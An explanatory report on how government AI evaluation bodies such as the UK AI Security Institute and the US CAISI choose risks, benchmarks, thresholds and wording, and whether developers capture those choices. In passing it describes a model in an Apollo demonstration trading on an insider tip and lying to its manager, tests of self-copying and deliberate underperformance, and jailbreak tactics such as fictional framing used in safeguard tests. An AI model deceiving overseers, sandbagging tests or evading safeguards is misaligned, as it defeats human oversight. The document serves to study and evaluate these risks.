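# How government AI evaluation bodies choose benchmarks and vocabulary, and whether developers shape them

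## What do government AI evaluation bodies do, and what do they choose?

A government AI evaluation body is a public office that tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and reports the dangers it finds to the rest of the government. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build most of these models and also run their own tests. The first of these offices, in Britain and the United States, date from November 2023, and several other governments have since set up similar ones.

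Government AI evaluation bodies work closely with the companies whose models they test. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) notes that analysts had already criticised this relationship, which has been productive but might affect the institutes' impartiality. A stronger criticism is that governments end up adopting the developers' own tests and vocabulary. Judging that criticism requires some knowledge of what these bodies are and where someone has to make a choice.

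### The bodies and their powers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute reports annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government has pledged a further £120 million in the October 2026 budget.

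The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month as the British one. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and most of its published work appears under that name. It has since changed its name again, and the new name is the title of NIST's page on its duties, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

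CAISI is small, with a budget of $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff.

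CAISI is also unsettled. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It may still publish some work, since NIST still lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. A month before the AP report, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to that White House office.

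Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can block the release of a model. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers. In November 2024 its leaders wrote that the government planned to give it a basis in law, but two years later the government still relies on requests to companies. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asks the companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with evaluation.

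Governments can stop a model by other means. In 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and according to Transformer, its results had little to do with the outcome, which came from a struggle among people with influence over the president. The influence of a testing office like this therefore depends mostly on how much other people use its findings. UK AISI does better in this respect. Transformer points out that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

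The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and started in early 2024 with €46.5 million in setup funding. The Commission has sole charge of general-purpose models, but national authorities police most AI products, so Araujo and colleagues slightly overstate the Office's role when they call it the regulator of the whole European AI market. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer of these models (Article 91), insist on access to a model to evaluate it (Article 92), and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it (Article 93). A developer that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). The Act allowed the Commission to impose such fines from 2 August 2026.

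Of the rest, Japan's institute is the closest to the British and US pattern. It dates from February 2024 and comes under the government's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. Singapore gave the job to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre. Canada set aside C$50 million for an institute, and South Korea opened one in November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute. France has an AI Evaluation Center that focuses more on innovation. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, place India, Brazil and Israel in a later wave. China has an AI Safety Network, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it. Many of these bodies meet in an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST now lists it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

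### The kinds of test

An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI model can do, will do or will refuse to do. *Our First Year*, the November 2024 review by UK AISI's then director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, calls the institute's evaluations "suites" because no single test can establish how risky a model is.

The quickest kind of test is the question set. Software gives the model hundreds of questions, which might include which of four solvents would ruin a given reaction, and marks the answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. DualChem, a recent benchmark, is meant to help government agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it came from Scale AI, a private company that also sells data and testing services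 to AI developers.

A model can score well on a benchmark from memory if the questions or answers were in its training data. This well-known problem, called contamination, inflates the score whether or not anyone intended it. Kore and Dhawan cite a warning from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, that developers can game benchmarks by deliberately training on them. The usual defence is to keep the tasks private, which is called a held-out benchmark, but then outsiders cannot see whether the questions were any good.

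Agent tasks test what a model does when it can act over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Evaluators might build an imitation company network, give the model one ordinary employee's login, and see whether it reaches the payroll database. These tasks are harder to score than they seem. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher interviewed by the Associated Press, gives the example of an agent that makes a huge mistake while booking a flight. The final booking can still look successful, so evaluators would have to read every step to find the mistake.

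In expert red-teaming, a specialist in the threat questions the model. For example, a virologist might spend a day posing as an attacker, asking follow-up questions and judging whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory. Experts can notice things that automatic marking misses, but the process is slow, and two virologists may disagree.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task beyond what they could do with the tools they already have. Ilott and Leung liken uplift studies to randomised controlled trials. Researchers might randomly split volunteers with no laboratory training into two groups, give one a search engine and the other a search engine plus the model, and have both attempt a harmless exercise that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates.

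Safeguard tests measure whether a model's protections hold. A tester requests a fraudulent email, gets a refusal, and then tries again by presenting the request as a scene in a novel, translating it into another language, or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. The result might be the number of hours it takes to get the model to comply. Because this doesn't measure the model's underlying capability, a model with very dangerous capabilities can do well on the test, and one too weak to do much harm can do badly.

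None of this work results in a licence. Ilott and Leung stress that UK AISI's tests are not government safety certificates and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. They add that the institute cannot publish everything because the results often contain sensitive material.

### Four choices

Every finding that a government AI evaluation body publishes depends on four choices: which risks to test, which measure to use, what score counts as serious, and which words to report the result in. The following statements are all true of an imaginary model.

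- It answers 78% of a set of hard chemistry questions correctly, where working chemists average 70%.
- In an uplift study with 50 novices in each group, 10 complete the exercise with a search engine alone and 12 with the model as well.
- It breaks into a simulated company network in 3 attempts out of 10.
- It advises job applicants with foreign-sounding names to ask for lower pay.

An evaluation body can truthfully report that it found no sign of a risk it never tested for, and government bodies differ in which risks they list. NIST tells CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and also to look for backdoors and foreign influence in the AI systems of US adversaries. Britain's AI Security Institute also lists cyber misuse, but adds whether a model does what its developers intend, whether people can control one that does not, and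 how AI might sway people's views. Kore and Dhawan report that the institute's remit has explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech since its name changed in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that shift, so in this case, at least, the public heard about the list from a minister.

Suppose the office does test chemistry. If it uses the question set, it can report that the model beats working chemists. If it uses the uplift study, it can report that two more novices in fifty succeeded. Both are accurate statements about the same model, but the question set measures what the model knows, while the uplift study measures what an untrained person manages to do with it. The uplift study is closer to what a government worries about, but it is also far slower and more expensive, so there is a constant temptation to use the question set instead.

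Somebody then has to decide how much capability is too much. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which extra safeguards or a new official status are meant to apply. The imaginary model has crossed a threshold of "better than an expert on the question set", but it is far from one of "doubles a novice's chance of success", since it raised that chance only from 20% to 24%. Test results cannot determine which threshold is right, because that depends on how much risk a society will accept and who bears it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without suitable mitigations. They named offensive chemical and biological capabilities and the evasion of human oversight, but did not set numerical thresholds. Ilott and Leung wrote six months later that UK AISI was working out specific thresholds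 with industry, academia and other governments, which gave developers a part in setting thresholds that their own models might cross.

Finally, the office chooses how to word the result. It could write that the model "raised novices' success by a fifth", or "by four percentage points", or that the study "found no statistically significant uplift". All three are correct. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 12 to plus 20 percentage points. The results are therefore consistent with both a useless model and one that doubles the success rate, but a minister who reads "no significant uplift" will probably feel reassured.

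Official phrases change further as others repeat them. On 29 November 2026, UK AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The next day, Burnham read a parliamentary committee their conclusion that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and he included their qualification that they "remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times' headline, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, keeps the "could" but omits the high uncertainty. Burnham also spoke of a "tipping point", the phrase WSOC-TV used in its headline, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

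In the United States, a presidential order of September 2026 replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers already use that term for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at everything, so a CAISI report on the "SI capabilities" of an ordinary chatbot now implies something that no evaluator tested.

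## What would show that developers shape those choices?

If a government office published a chemistry test that closely resembled one an AI company was already using, critics might call this regulatory capture, in which an industry steers public decisions towards its own interest and away from the public's. The office might answer that the company's test was the best available. Scholars have argued over cases like this in other industries for more than fifty years, and much of what they learned applies to AI testing.

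### What capture means

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire their own regulation and that it then works mainly for their benefit. The article is now closely associated with the idea of "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He expected any industry with enough political power to use the state to keep out new rivals. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not allowed a new trunk airline since it was created in 1938.

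He also looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks took business from railways mainly on short journeys, so railways had the most to gain from strict limits in states where the average rail haul was short. Those states did tend to have stricter limits, while states with many farm trucks or good roads tended to have looser ones. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits between states.

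That pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the railways caused any particular limit. Stigler had better evidence from Texas and Louisiana. Both allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but just 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. It is hard to see why anyone but a railway would want such a rule. An odd detail like this is stronger evidence than a general fit with the theory, and the same should hold for AI tests.

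Later writers added other routes to influence. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the theory and evidence, with an emphasis on utilities. The routes it covers include the hope of a job in the industry, coercive pressure, and lobbying by supplying information. The last matters most for AI testing, since developers know things about their models that nobody else does.

In the legal scholar James Kwak's account of cultural capture, regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they identify with, know socially or look up to. An official who used to work at an AI company might fit all three descriptions. Cultural capture works without pressure or reward, so it could also explain why an office describes risks in a developer's words even though nobody asked it to.

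Companies can also weaken officials' scrutiny by sending them more material than they can assess. Later researchers credit this idea, known as information overload, to the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. A small testing office that received thousands of pages of a developer's own results a week before a launch would probably rely on the developer's summary.

### Why resemblance is not proof

The most demanding definition comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They count regulation as captured only if the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to do three things:

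- give an account of the public interest that others could challenge and show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

It would take a lot of evidence to show that the chemistry test qualifies. A critic would have to argue that an uplift study would serve the public better than a set of exam questions, then show that the office planned an uplift study and switched to the questions. The critic would also need evidence, such as an email, that the developer pressed for the switch because it expected the questions to make its model look safer. The resemblance between the two tests establishes none of this. Even an exact copy might serve the public well, if the company's test was the best available.

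Carpenter and Moss set such a high standard because they think scholars and journalists have diagnosed capture far too easily. They partly blame Stigler for advising researchers to infer a law's real purpose from its actual effects. They cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Tests raise much the same problem, because every test suits some developers better than others, so one can always name a company that gained from the government's choice.

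Carpenter and Moss are just as strict about documents. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway regulator, because it would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a prediction by someone who may have had an interest in the matter. An AI executive's boast about influence over a testing institute would have the same weakness.

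They acknowledge that their standard may miss real cases. They suggest that the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting it in American history, but even there they find proof of the industry's part elusive. Proof is even harder to get in AI testing, because most dealings between an office and a developer are confidential. A lack of proof of intent would therefore be only weak evidence that there was no intent.

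Some scholars define capture more broadly. Sidney Shapiro, a law professor, says it happens when agencies "consistently adopt regulatory policies" that the regulated companies favour. By that definition, an office that kept choosing tests developers liked would be captured, whatever its reasons. Shapiro and Carpenter both spoke at a panel on telling capture from mere influence, according to The Regulatory Review. People who disagree about whether AI developers have captured a government office may agree on the facts but define capture differently.

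The British and American institutes also write no binding rules and cannot keep a rival out of the market, so a closer match is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry makes regulation weaker or cheaper to comply with. In testing, the equivalent would be an easier test, a higher threshold or a risk quietly dropped from the list. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves some. A government test that a developer had tilted in its own favour could still be better than none.

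### What researchers have found about AI companies

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked experts how industry influences US policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. They found people through published lists, web searches and referrals, sought a range of backgrounds and ideologies, and contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five were with researchers, and ten were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of those ten were in Europe.

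Two authors drew up categories, the other two applied them independently to the transcripts, and the first pair settled any disagreements. The four describe agreement as very high but give no figure.

Interviewees cited agenda-setting as an important means of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. They cited advocacy, which covers lobbying and private meetings, in 13, industry influence over academics in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9. Information overload came up once, when an interviewee mentioned the many industry comments NIST received on its AI risk framework.

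The 15 interviewees who cited agenda-setting did not necessarily think that companies choose the government's measures. Agenda-setting in this study includes setting default metrics, but also warning politicians about an arms race with China, steering attention towards some harms and away from others, and promoting self-regulation. The study's example of a misleading metric is the demographic diversity of the people in AI-generated text and images, which companies were said to treat as the goal of AI ethics.

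The interviewers also showed people a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered. This probably raised the counts, because people recognise an item on a list more easily than they think of it unprompted.

Most of the interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy. Seven worried about the influence of technical or social status, but none suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation. That makes it hard to meet Carpenter and Moss's first requirement, because people who disagree about the public interest will disagree about which tests depart from it.

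Interviews like these record what well-placed people believe about influence. Those beliefs deserve some weight because several interviewees had watched lobbying firsthand, but Wei and colleagues do not trace any government test to a company. They could hardly have done so in early 2024, when the UK institute was about three months old.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, ranging from lobbying and job moves to breaking the law and shaping public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles from two very different sources.

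The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from a pool they had collected because the articles seemed relevant to capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The first period also included the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. A Google News search for these periods returned 24,629 results. The researchers kept only Reuters stories whose headlines contained a word from a list that included "musk", "openai", "antitrust" and "regulat", screened those by title, and sampled the 75 from the 181 that remained.

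Two people read each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none in common for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. This procedure is reasonable, but the final count of 249 instances depends heavily on discussion within one team, and two other careful readers could well have reached a different number.

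The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves, but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. For job moves between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. Every article in the researchers' own set described some form of capture, while eleven of the Reuters stories described none. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge the risk of sampling bias and say they are not trying to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which is more than these counts can support.

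One of their 27 mechanisms, "government adopting industry framing", comes close to the complaint about AI testing. It applies when officials adopt or repeat positions that industry favours while ignoring or playing down others. A reader can identify this from an official's words alone, so the label doesn't establish why the official chose them. In the articles, it appeared most often alongside arguments about economic competitiveness, which have little to do with measuring models.

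News reports are a poor place to look for influence over measurement. Reporters write about lawsuits, fines and public disputes, not about an official quietly deciding to reuse a company's question set. Headline words such as "antitrust" would also have selected for stories about conflict.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

Neither study can show why a government's test resembles a company's, and capture is only one possible reason. Another is that developers have worked on these measurements for longer, and a competent office might reach the same methods without any pressure. Where cooperation is voluntary, an office that needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model may settle for tests the developer will accept. Both sides may also have taken their tests from the same academic papers. Finally, the government may have wanted a particular measure for its own political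 reasons, and a company's test happened to suit it.

These explanations lead to different expectations about the record.

| Explanation | Who used the measure first | Who built it | When the developer's and the government's interests conflict | What the tests leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | A developer | A developer, or a group that depends on one | The developer gets its way, through an easier test or a softer finding | Risks that would cost or embarrass developers |
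| Expertise | Whoever has the most skilled staff, often a developer | Specialists, wherever they work | The office follows the technical evidence even if the developer objects | Risks that nobody can yet measure well |
| Voluntary cooperation | A developer, or both sides in joint work | Either side, or both together | The office gives way where it needs access and holds firm where it does not | Tests that need models or data that developers withhold |
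| Shared academic sources | A university or independent group | The same group | Both sides keep the published test until researchers find fault with it | Subjects that academics neglect or cannot afford to study |
| The government's own aims | The government, or anyone whose test suited it | The government, or a contractor working to its instructions | The government gets its way | Risks that ministers do not care about or find awkward |

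It is usually easiest to check who used a measure first, but finding that a developer did is weak evidence of capture. Developers were testing their own models before any of these offices existed, so they will often have been first whether an office adopted the measure because of capture, expertise or cooperation. Clear evidence that a government or university had the measure before any company did would be more useful, because it would count against the simplest version of the capture explanation.

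Knowing who built a test helps more, as long as somebody also checks who paid for it. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies fund academic laboratories and that researchers often depend on companies for computing power. One recalled asking a small group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large percentage had. A university's name on a benchmark therefore doesn't rule out a developer's influence earlier on.

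The best evidence should come from cases in which the developer and the government want different things. In many cases they want the same thing. If the US centre reports security flaws in a Chinese model, this suits both Washington and the model's American competitors, so nobody can tell whose interest decided the matter. A finding that would delay an American company's launch is a much better test.

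Capture and voluntary cooperation are difficult to tell apart, because an office would sometimes give way to developers under either. The difference should appear when an office can test a model without the developer's permission. Anyone can download an open-weight model, for example, and the EU AI Office has a legal right to demand access. If an office tests more severely then, its dependence on developers for access was probably why it gave way. If it still uses the developers' preferred measures, the cause is something else, which could be capture but could also be expertise or a shared academic source.

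Omissions are the hardest to interpret, because several parties may want the same omission. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees complained that attention to text and image generation lets the use of AI in policing, warfare and surveillance go ignored. Developers may prefer this, but so may governments, whose own agencies use AI for these purposes. Even when a minister announces an omission, as with bias in Britain, outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether any company asked for it.

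More than one explanation can also be true of the same decision. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials who worked on preventing cybercrime. The former officials gave Congress useful information based on real expertise, mixed with points that served the company. In Tai's formal model of this kind of mixture, set out in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, an industry can spend money to produce information that improves policy and also shifts the regulator's preferences towards its own. The chance to shift those preferences can give the industry a reason to produce more information, so a regulator that nobody could influence might learn less.

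## How does the UK institute decide what to test?

UK AISI has explained its choice of tests several times, and its reasons have changed along with the tests. The earliest full account is *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024), published when the institute had about two dozen researchers. The institute took three risk areas (misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems) from a discussion paper the government published before the Bletchley summit, and added a fourth, safeguards.

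The institute's work on misuse concentrated on chemistry, biology and cyber attacks. Its work on societal impacts covered effects on individuals as well as on society. Its work on autonomous systems covered models that might copy themselves online, deceive people or create models more capable than themselves.

UK AISI wrote that it had "scoped and prioritised" this agenda "based on engagement across industry and academia", so companies had a say. But the institute did not name them or describe what they asked for, and the three broad areas were in the government's paper before the institute settled the agenda. Industry may have influenced what went under each heading, or the paper itself, but the statement does not show whether it did.

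### How the institute picks risks and models

The institute said it would start with risks that were "both significant and plausible" and that its own staff or partners could work on. Its agenda therefore depends partly on who already works on a subject. For the summit, the security firm Trail of Bits helped assess whether language models could help a novice carry out a cyber attack, and Faculty AI, a British AI company, helped break models' safeguards. Three research groups, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, supplied demonstrations of autonomous systems. In Apollo's demonstration, a model managed a fictional company's share portfolio and received an inside tip from a fictional colleague. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied to its manager about it afterwards.

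None of these five partners builds frontier models. But METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release in March 2023. A developer could therefore have influenced the field these tests came from without speaking to the institute.

UK AISI could not test every model, so it chose by the amount of computing used in training, which roughly predicts how capable a model is, and by how many people were likely to get access to it. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from autumn 2024, the institute described concentrating on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and acknowledged that this could miss other dangerous systems. A small model trained only on biological data might be one. Choosing this way also directs most of the institute's attention to the few companies that can pay for the largest training runs, whether or not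 those companies want it.

The institute can test only the models it can access. In September 2026 it reported that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. By mid-October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In this case the US government had more say than any developer over what the institute could test.

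*Early lessons* also explains the choice of risks more fully. UK AISI concentrated on those with the greatest potential for harm, favoured subjects where a government has special expertise, such as national security, and tried not to duplicate other people's work. To decide which risks were critical, it used the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the team drafting the report, which draws on experts from 30 countries. Ilott and Leung mention that UK AISI provides the report's secretariat, so the report is a less independent check than it sounds.

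The rule against duplication is in some tension with the list, because developers were already testing their models for autonomy and for help with biological weapons. But UK AISI also wants to verify what companies claim about their own models, and checking a claim about biology requires testing biology, so its tests will inevitably resemble the developers' to some extent.

The kind of test a model gets depends largely on time. In a scheme the institute was piloting in 2024, staff start with automated tests that take a few days. If these suggest a jump over earlier models, staff spend another week or two on manual work, including some expert red-teaming. Only a large jump or a worrying result leads to full red-teaming or an uplift study, which can take several weeks. If the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody runs the better test that might have found it. UK AISI lists this as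 an open problem.

### How the list changed

The institute kept the four areas through 2024, although its societal impacts team also began to look at crime and social destabilisation. The main reorganisation came in AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, which the British technology trade association techUK (2025) dates to 6 May 2025. The institute had become the AI Security Institute three months earlier, a change it later linked to "a clearer, more focused remit".

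The new agenda had six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Much of this was renaming. Chemistry and biology became part of "dual-use science", about which the institute gave no details. The institute split societal impacts in two. It put manipulation and emotional attachment under "human influence", and overreliance on AI, unstable markets and threats to jobs under "societal resilience". It moved safeguards from the list of risks to a separate programme on solutions. UK AISI described only societal resilience as new for 2025.

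The government itself seems to have chosen criminal misuse, which is now a separate area of the institute's work. The Home Office, law enforcement and national security officials help the institute work out how criminals might use AI. With government partners, the institute wrote a set of requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. It added reworded versions, gave the requests to various models, and had another model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The test measures only whether a model complies with a single written request, so a model could score badly for confidently giving useless advice.

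Bias disappeared from the list after UK AISI had spent a year moving away from the subject, although Peter Kyle's announcement in February 2025 makes it look like a sudden decision by ministers. In February 2024 the institute said its later work on societal impacts would concentrate on psychological and epistemic effects, meaning effects on what people feel and believe. By that autumn, its description of the area did not mention bias.

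AISI changed its headings again in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on tests of more than 30 systems. "Loss of control" now had its own chapter on whether models could copy themselves or deliberately do badly in tests. The best success rate on a set of self-copying tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by the summer of 2025. Criminal misuse had no heading. "Societal impacts" returned, but the institute limited it to effects "closely coupled with capability progress". It left out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects", although its research agenda had included threats to jobs seven months earlier.

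In 2026 the AI Security Institute listed alignment (whether models behave as intended) and control (how to oversee those that do not) as separate research areas. That October, the institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now appearing during model development, before any release.

Ministers also added to the institute's work. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports AI minister Kanishka Narayan's announcement that UK AISI and other agencies would develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. By then, models had hacked real organisations during tests, which gave both the government and the institute a reason to change what the institute tested.

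### How the institute built "The Last Ones"

Once it has a list of risks, the institute still has to decide how to measure each one. Its best-known cyber test, "The Last Ones", is a useful example because the institute has reported how the test works as well as the scores.

UK AISI began testing cyber skills in 2023 by questioning models in a chat. It then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine many. The institute's May 2025 agenda therefore included plans to build cyber ranges, which are networks of computers that imitate a real target.

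The target in "The Last Ones" is an imaginary company. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its network as about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network, as if it had already tricked an employee. The 32-step attack then requires it to identify the machines, exploit their weaknesses, steal passwords or other credentials, and move from one machine to the next until it can take sensitive data from a protected database.

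*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the rest of the set-up. A simple program lets the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The model has Kali Linux, a standard collection of tools for security testers, and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. When the record of its work gets too long, the program condenses it so that the model can continue.

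UK AISI says it built "The Last Ones" itself and describes its ranges as "expert-built". In its posts on the results from April, May and July 2026, it does not credit any AI developer with a part in the design.

The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. This estimate has less support than its figures for a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute timed human experts on more than a third of those tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, but it reports no such timing for the whole cyber range. An error in the 20-hour figure would not affect the institute's calculation of how quickly models are becoming able to do longer tasks, because that calculation excludes its cyber ranges. The error could still mislead readers, since the figure also appears in press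 coverage such as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

UK AISI counts the steps a model completes in each attempt and groups them into nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. It also counts how many attempts reach the end. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Depending on the measure, one could accurately report that Mythos Preview usually failed to finish, or that it completed more than two-thirds of the steps on average.

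In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Chance could easily explain the difference, because three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. A second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment, gave better evidence of improvement. No model had finished it before, and the newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

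The token limit also affects the scores. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score. On the shorter tasks, UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens, because without that limit the latest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate the length of task they can manage.

The range is also easier than many real targets, because nobody is defending the network and the model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access. After models began to pass the test, the institute said it would next build harder ranges with active defences. If the capture explanation were right here, we would expect pressure towards an easier test.

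Anthropic had reported a similar test by March 2025, two months before UK AISI listed cyber ranges as future work. In experiments with Carnegie Mellon University, Claude attacked simulated networks of about 50 computers. But security professionals had trained on cyber ranges for years before anyone tested a language model on one. The dates are consistent with UK AISI having borrowed the idea from Anthropic, from its own security experts or from colleagues at the National Cyber Security Centre.

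### Two earlier tests

In a much simpler early biology test, the institute's researchers asked a series of models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The questions were probably not four-option multiple choice, since guessing would score about 25%.

The rise is striking, but the 60% is hard to interpret because UK AISI gave no human score to compare it with. For the later tests in the *Trends Report*, the institute privately developed more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry and gave them to people with doctorates or similar experience. The biologists averaged 38% and the chemists 48%. A score of 60% would be far above the experts' average on the later biology test, but might have been far below it on the early test.

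Developers and academics had both tested models' biological knowledge before the British question set. MMLU, a benchmark that academics published in 2020, includes questions on virology and college biology, and OpenAI reported GPT-4's overall score on it in March 2023. In July 2023 Anthropic described having biosecurity experts question its models. Either group could therefore have influenced the British questions, but a quiz is such an obvious way to test knowledge that the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

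UK AISI has since moved closer to measuring practical help. It found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This finding is more awkward for developers than a high quiz score because it concerns what untrained users can do with the product.

The careers test had less to do with companies' tests for catastrophic risk. UK AISI's researchers invented teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, then changed only their sex or their parents' occupations. They had a model play the teenager's friend and recommend a career. When a teenager who liked French and History had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian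 74%.

The institute called this a new evaluation and said it wanted to measure a concrete effect on people, in this case a difference in earnings. The researchers also repeated an academic study of stereotypes in AI-generated images by Bianchi and colleagues (2023), crediting it and using the same prompts on newer models.

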